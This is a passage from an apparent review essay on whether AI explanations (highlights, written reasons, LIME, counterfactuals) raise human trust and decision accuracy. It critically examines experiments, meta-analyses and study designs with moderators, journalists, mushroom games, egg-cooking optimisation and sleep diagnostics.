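Few of these experiments involved people who do similar work for a living. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), an exception, tested 25 content moderators employed by Snapchat and found that structured explanations made them faster. Greater speed alone does not show that they made better decisions or trusted the system more. The posts also came from a public dataset and differed in style from those the moderators usually review.

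The 27 journalists in the disinformation experiment trusted the AI less than crowdworkers did when shown only its score or when shown highlights. With written reasons, the difference was not significant. Neither kind of explanation significantly raised the journalists' trust in ratings made after each item, but both did in ratings made at the end of the session. Each group had only eight to ten journalists, so the results are too uncertain to show which explanation suits professionals better.

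The journalists and the tutors were both harder to persuade than lay participants, but only the journalists had good reason to be, because they were right 88% of the time on their own and the AI was right 75% of the time. The tutors were right about 70% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4. An explanation that makes professionals defer more would probably have made the tutors more accurate and the journalists less accurate, even if both groups had given it the same high rating.

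### How an unfaithful explanation can win

People who rate an explanation can see the text, the verdict and the explanation, but usually not what the classifier responded to. They can therefore give higher ratings to clear or convincing explanations, but they can favor faithful ones only if unfaithful ones look worse.

Suppose a fake-review classifier has learned to call any review longer than 150 words fake. A faithful explanation would be "This review is 162 words long." Most people would find that absurd and would rightly trust the classifier less. A language model that sees only the review and the verdict could instead point to repeated praise and a lack of criticism. People would prefer that explanation and might trust the classifier more. If the classifier then calls a long, honest review fake, the language model would find something suspicious in that one too, because most long reviews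 contain a repeated phrase or an odd detail.

The written explanation earned more trust because it hid the classifier's fault. A well-written paragraph about theology would likewise have raised trust in the newsgroup classifier by hiding its reliance on the words "Posting" and "Host". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence and obscure a model's failures.

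Highlights can also mislead, but they leave less room for invention because they can mark only words in the text. A word like "Host" looks strange however neatly it is coloured. Written reasons can work such words into a story, omit them, or cite a consideration the classifier never used.

Naveed and colleagues recognise the danger of persuasive but misleading explanations. But they argue that a faithful explanation is of little use if nobody understands it, and that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision. Their argument is reasonable when the user only wants to judge the review. The contradiction about the daughter and the son is evidence that the review is fake, whether or not the classifier used it. However, it is not evidence that the classifier is reliable. The questionnaire asked people about their trust in the system's decision,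 so it matters whether the system based that decision on the reasons given.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair experiment would use one classifier and explain the same verdicts in both formats. It would also vary the format separately from the content, because Naveed and colleagues changed both at once. Four displays would be enough to separate them:

| | Highlights | Written reasons |
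|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The words that decided the verdict | Sentences that name those words and say how they counted |
| **Plausible only** | Words that people would have picked | Convincing reasons written without knowing the decisive words |

If people trusted both written versions more than both highlighted ones, the difference would be due to format, whereas greater trust in both plausible versions would be due to content. A fifth group that saw only the verdict would show whether any of the four versions raised trust.

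The researchers would first have to check the written reasons against the classifier. To remove the contradiction in the toy review, they could replace "my son's birthday" with "her birthday" and correct the pronouns that follow. If the classifier's confidence that the review was fake fell, the contradiction probably contributed to its prediction. If nothing changed, they would also need to remove the other cited faults, since any one of them might be enough to keep the prediction the same.

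Each participant should see only one display, so that people don't judge highlights against a full argument shown beside them. The classifier should be wrong often enough to show whether people accept its mistakes. The researchers would then report stated trust and how often people followed right and wrong verdicts as separate results. The prompts for the written reasons should not ask for a convincing text unless the study aims to test persuasion.

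Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. In the tutoring study, over-reliance was 5 points higher with written reasons than with highlights, and 95 people who used both displays were barely enough to detect the difference. A study with the same design would need roughly 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. It would need more if each person saw only one display, because differences between people would add noise.

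Researchers can also estimate in advance whether an explanation could add useful information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging explanations by how much they could improve a decision, and applies this to two earlier experiments with highlights, one on hotel reviews and one on beer and book reviews. For the beer and book reviews, nearly all the explanations could add almost nothing to people's own judgement. According to the paper, researchers could have used this calculation to predict before the experiment that the explanations would not help. They could apply the same calculation to written reasons to see whether those contain useful information or only make the verdict sound better.

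## Pooled studies, and gains found outside text

Most of the experiments described so far had about 100 people per group or fewer, too few to detect a small effect of highlights reliably. A meta-analysis tries to solve this by combining many studies into one estimate, with more weight for the more precise ones. In the usual random-effects model, each study gets this weight:

**weight = 1 / (*v* + *τ*²)**

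Here *v* is the sampling variance of a study's result, which shrinks as more people take part, and *τ*² measures how much the true effect varies from study to study. A fixed-effect model sets *τ*² to zero, on the assumption that all the studies measure the same effect.

If sixteen experiments on the same effect each have a standard error of 0.2 points on a trust scale, the pooled standard error is 0.05. But pooling cancels only errors that differ between studies. If every experiment showed the display without explanations first, and people came to trust the system more with practice, the pooled estimate would include the full effect of practice, and its small standard error would make it look more reliable than it is.

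### Ninety studies of explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. Their random-effects model gave a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218, and their fixed-effect model gave 0.204. Explainability and trust therefore share about 4% of their variance (0.196²). Atf and Lewis call this correlation moderate in their abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use in the paper.

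Later the paper gives the correlation as 0.194 instead, with an interval of 0.174 to 0.210 and a test statistic of 7.68. The interval and the statistic are inconsistent, since that statistic would imply an interval of about 0.15 to 0.24. The correlation is weak and positive either way.

The results varied a lot, and an estimated 78% of that variation (*I*²) reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Given the paper's between-study variance (*τ*²) of 0.009, the true correlation in a new study of this kind could easily be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.37. The published interval is much narrower because it describes only the average.

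Atf and Lewis checked for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. If small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, one side of the plot has fewer points. They judged their plot symmetrical and concluded there was little bias, but they report no statistical test. Judging such a plot by eye is unreliable, especially when the true effects differ this much between studies.

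A shared variance of 4% can correspond to a useful effect. In an experiment with two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, a correlation of 0.196 would mean that explanations raised trust by about 0.4 standard deviations. The pooled figure does not establish such a gain, because not all of the 90 studies were experiments of this kind.

Seventeen of the studies dealt with data governance and ethics, and 22 with algorithmic transparency and bias. Forty presented explanations in interactive dashboards, 25 as narratives, and 20 as charts or similar visual tools. The paper has no separate category for words highlighted in a text, so even a clear average effect of explanations might not apply to highlights.

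A halo effect can also make people's trust in a system correlate with how explainable it seems, even if explanations have no effect. In the tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, highlights did not raise trust, but average trust and average perceived understanding still correlated at about 0.97 across the nine groups. This was mainly because both were much lower for the worst classifier.

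Atf and Lewis also don't explain how some studies in their pool produced a correlation with trust. They say they excluded qualitative and mixed studies that reported no statistical indicators, but they count 30 studies that measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Those studies may have reported statistics as well.

The researchers looked for statistics including correlation coefficients and composite reliability, a measure of how well the items in a questionnaire fit together. Surveys often report both, but an experiment that compares group averages may report neither. This rule could therefore have excluded some of the studies that most directly test whether adding an explanation changes trust.

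### Pooled results on decisions

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

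| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers found signs that experiments showing this kind of gain were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

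Neither showing people explanations nor showing them the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give less attention to both. This is useful evidence against a large, general benefit of explanations, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Results with and without explanations can come from different experiments, with different tasks, people and AI systems, and *I*² for the comparison with the better of human or AI alone was 97.7%. A modest benefit could easily go undetected amid that much variation. Explanations might also help with some kinds of AI and harm with others. The researchers suspect such interactions but had too few studies to test for them.

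Another problem is that the weights reflect how much participants varied but not how many items each participant judged. One experiment in the pool used 500 images, while the 2022 follow-up to the tweet experiment used as few as 15 items. With so few items, one or two odd ones can change the result, and recruiting more people does not help.

The last row of the table fits the earlier results on hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same design and a 73% accurate AI for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They could have reached 69% by blindly taking the AI's answer in about 78% of cases. On bird pictures, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Blindly deferring to a 73% accurate AI would have lowered their accuracy, so they must have had some idea of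 when it was right.

An earlier meta-analysis, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, pooled 44 studies from nine papers. It found that explanations were more effective with text than with tables of data, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions. But nine papers are a small base, and studies from the same paper often share a task or a classifier. A few tasks like the hotel reviews, where people gain from almost anything that makes them defer more, could have produced the difference. The comparison with tables also doesn't show whether adding highlights to a verdict helps.

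*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar split among earlier studies. The two it found in which explanations helped people more than the AI's prediction alone used food pictures and hotel reviews. The studies that found no added benefit used data such as loan records and house prices, but they also set more complicated tasks, so the researchers tested explanations on tabular data with a simple two-way choice.

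Their 300 participants predicted either a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw a rule listing the facts that were enough to produce it. The rules did not significantly improve accuracy for income (p = 0.28) or reoffending (p above 0.75). With 50 people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of three or four percentage points.

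### A mushroom game with a good and a bad adviser

Some experiments on non-text tasks found that explanations raised trust. In *AI Trust* (de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues, 2023), 215 people played a game deciding whether to eat or avoid mushrooms, and the researchers analysed data from 211. The advice came from decision trees that used eight mushroom characteristics, such as odour and cap colour.

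One group saw only the advice. A second also saw LIME's estimate of how much each characteristic affected the advice. A third saw counterfactuals, examples of how the mushroom would have to differ for the advice to change. Everyone played two games of 12 mushrooms, one with a model that was 96% accurate and one with a model that was 60% accurate, and learned after each decision whether it was good.

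| Display | Trust, eight traits (0 to 7) | Trust, one question (0 to 7) | Advice followed, 96% model | Advice followed, 60% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 4.50 | 3.97 | 84% | 84% |
| Counterfactuals | 4.60 | 4.02 | 84% | 81% |
| LIME | 4.98 | 4.45 | 93% | 75% |

LIME significantly raised trust on the eight-trait scale, while counterfactuals did not. The effect of the display on the single question was not significant (p = 0.10), but that question was a less precise measure. LIME raised trust by 0.48 points over advice alone on both measures, so they agree better than the significance tests suggest.

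One of the eight traits is "transparent". After seeing an explanation, people could rate the system as more transparent without trusting it more. That can't account for the whole gain, because the rating for "transparent" alone would have had to rise by nearly four points.

The order of conditions cannot explain the gain either, because each person saw only one display. The researchers also varied which model came first.

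The rates at which people followed the models' advice are more impressive than the trust scores. People who saw only the advice followed both models equally often, despite the feedback. Those who saw LIME explanations followed the good model more and the bad one less, which is what designers should want. The abstract's warning that explanations seem to cause over-reliance when a system's performance is not guaranteed fits the trust ratings, which were higher with LIME even for the bad model. It does not fit how people acted, since those with LIME followed the bad model's advice less than anyone else.

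De Brito Duarte and colleagues suggest that LIME's display also showed players how uncertain the model was. If so, a confidence score might have worked equally well, but no group saw one. The weights also gave players information they lacked, since few would know which characteristics mark a poisonous mushroom, whereas highlighting an insult in a tweet tells most readers much less.

### Explanations that contained hints

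*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) examined Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings by testing some and using the results to choose the next. Christin Seifert, who co-authored the tweet experiment, also worked on this study. The 213 participants adjusted an imaginary egg-cooking machine with six settings, including the egg's mass and the altitude. A program recommended slightly wrong values, and participants had five attempts to correct them to produce a soft-boiled egg.

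Everyone first cooked three eggs with only the recommended values, then three more with an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text, with 71 people in each group. The share of eggs cooked successfully rose from 29% to 54%, and trust rose significantly. The three formats did about equally well.

The explanations gave people much of the answer by showing which settings to leave alone, which to adjust and within what range. For the ostrich egg, for example, the program recommended a starting temperature of 32 degrees, the explanation gave a range of 32 to 34, and the right value was 34. Highlights on a review don't similarly narrow down the answer when the verdict is already on screen.

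The order of conditions could also account for the gain in trust. Participants always used the version without explanations first, after a single practice egg, and no group did both rounds without explanations. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs so that people could not reuse the same settings, but participants could still get better at using the sliders and feedback. Cooking more eggs successfully may also have raised their trust, whether or not the explanations caused the success.

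The trust scores give some reason to doubt that the explanations caused the gain. The researchers used the same 19-statement questionnaire as the tweet experiment, and the total rose from 58.6 to 61.2, or about 0.14 points per statement. Going by the rounded averages, about half of that rise came from the statements about similar systems and automation in general. Explanations are unlikely to affect those answers, but using the machine a second time might well make people feel more familiar with such systems.

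The researchers also point out that participants probably had few expectations about which settings should matter, so the explanations were unlikely to surprise them. If surprising reasons lower trust, explanations were more likely to raise trust in this task than they are with film reviews.

### Eight professionals and four recordings

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested eight professionals who mark brief disturbances of sleep, called arousals, in overnight recordings. A neural network suggested where arousals began. The comparison version showed only these suggestions. The version with explanations also showed the network's confidence over time, the threshold it used, and which parts of which signals had influenced it most.

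Participants rated their trust at 8.8 out of 10 for the version with explanations and 7.3 for the one without. Each person used the versions in a random order, so order is unlikely to explain the difference, though with only eight people the orders could have been unbalanced by chance. But participants rated both versions in one questionnaire at the end of the study, so the scores may partly reflect which version they preferred, much like the side-by-side ratings of highlights and written reasons. The version with explanations also added several features at once, and people found the confidence display about as helpful as the marked signals (8.5 and 8.4 out of 10).

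The researchers also report that explanations improved performance by 18% on average, and by 30% when people first marked a recording by themselves and then checked it against the AI. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of real arousals that people found with the share of their marks that were correct. The percentages come from dividing the professionals' score by the AI's own score on the same recording:

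| AI suggestions appeared | Explanations | Professionals with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After manual marking | No | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| After manual marking | Yes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| From the start | No | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start | Yes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Each row is based on a different patient's recording, which was the same for every participant. The AI happened to do worse on the two recordings with explanations. Across both timings, the professionals scored 0.57 with explanations and 0.55 without, while the AI scored 0.65 on the recordings with explanations and 0.75 on those without. If the professionals had scored 0.55 both times, the ratio of their score to the AI's would still have shown a gain of about 15%. Dividing by the AI's score makes sense if recordings that are hard for the AI are equally hard for people, but four recordings are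 too few to establish that.

These scores also depend on who decides what counts as an arousal. The table uses labels from the dataset that trained the AI. For the two recordings that participants first marked by themselves, Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from people's unaided marks. Measured against that consensus, participants' average F1 was 0.57 both before and after they saw the AI's suggestions. The AI may have brought the professionals closer to the labels it was trained on without making them more accurate.

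Explanations also doubled the median session time, from 18 to 36 minutes, when suggestions appeared from the start. One participant praised the AI for marking 95% of arousals correctly and accepted a great many of its suggestions, but only 24% of that person's final marks matched the consensus, the lowest share in the study.
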